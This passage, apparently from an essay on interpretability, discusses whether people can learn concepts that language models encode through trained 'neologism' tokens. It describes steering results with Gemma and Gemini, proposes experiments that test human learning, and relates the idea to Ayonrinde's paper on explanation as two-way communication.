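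A trained neologism is a list of numbers attached to a token. A user can type it into a prompt and get a certain kind of answer without knowing how it works. Successful steering is evidence that the model has the concept, but not that the user does.

Hewitt and colleagues would count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request for answers that are short but good in the machine's sense. This is a reasonable standard for control. It doesn't establish that people have learned the concept, although using the word may be a way to learn it. Children learn most words by hearing and trying them in many sentences, and a user can likewise try a neologism with "not", with "slightly" or on an unfamiliar topic and see how the machine responds. One small discovery of this kind was the refusal that followed "extremely not good".

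The follow-up study contains a better candidate for a machine's concept than any of the seven simple ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, which Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. The word for "likely" succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples instead. When a prompt asked for all three properties, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. Only 4% of Gemma's answers were short when the request was for likely answers with numbers, so it had not simply learned to write less.

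Gemma learned from examples to write answers that Gemini rates as more probable. The researchers could measure that probability without knowing what the answers had in common, so the "likely" word would make a good test of whether people can learn a machine's concept. One group could study pairs of answers, one produced with the word and one without, while another group studied unrelated pairs. Both groups would then see new pairs and try to pick the answer to which Gemini assigns the higher probability. If the first group did better, they would have learned something about the concept, whether or not they could put it into English. A third group could read Gemma's own description of the word, to test whether it helps people or only machines.

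Kola Ayonrinde's 2025 position paper *Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* argues that interpretability research has worked mainly on making explanations faithful to the model and has paid too little attention to the person who has to understand them. It proposes two ways of teaching people a model's concepts. In pre-explanation learning, people learn the concepts before they get an explanation that relies on them. In Mechanistic Socratic explanation, they learn the concepts during the explanation, through a back-and-forth. The grandmaster study was close to pre-explanation learning, since the players worked through examples before facing new positions. Trying out a neologism in one sentence after another is closer to the Socratic method, except that the model doesn't track what the user has failed to grasp.

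That omission matters because a concept can be beyond a particular learner. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is slightly too hard to do alone but possible with some help. They think this gave world-champion chess players a better chance than others of learning AlphaZero's ideas. But training a neologism checks only that a model can use the word. A study with people would have to find out who can learn it, which may well differ between experts and beginners.
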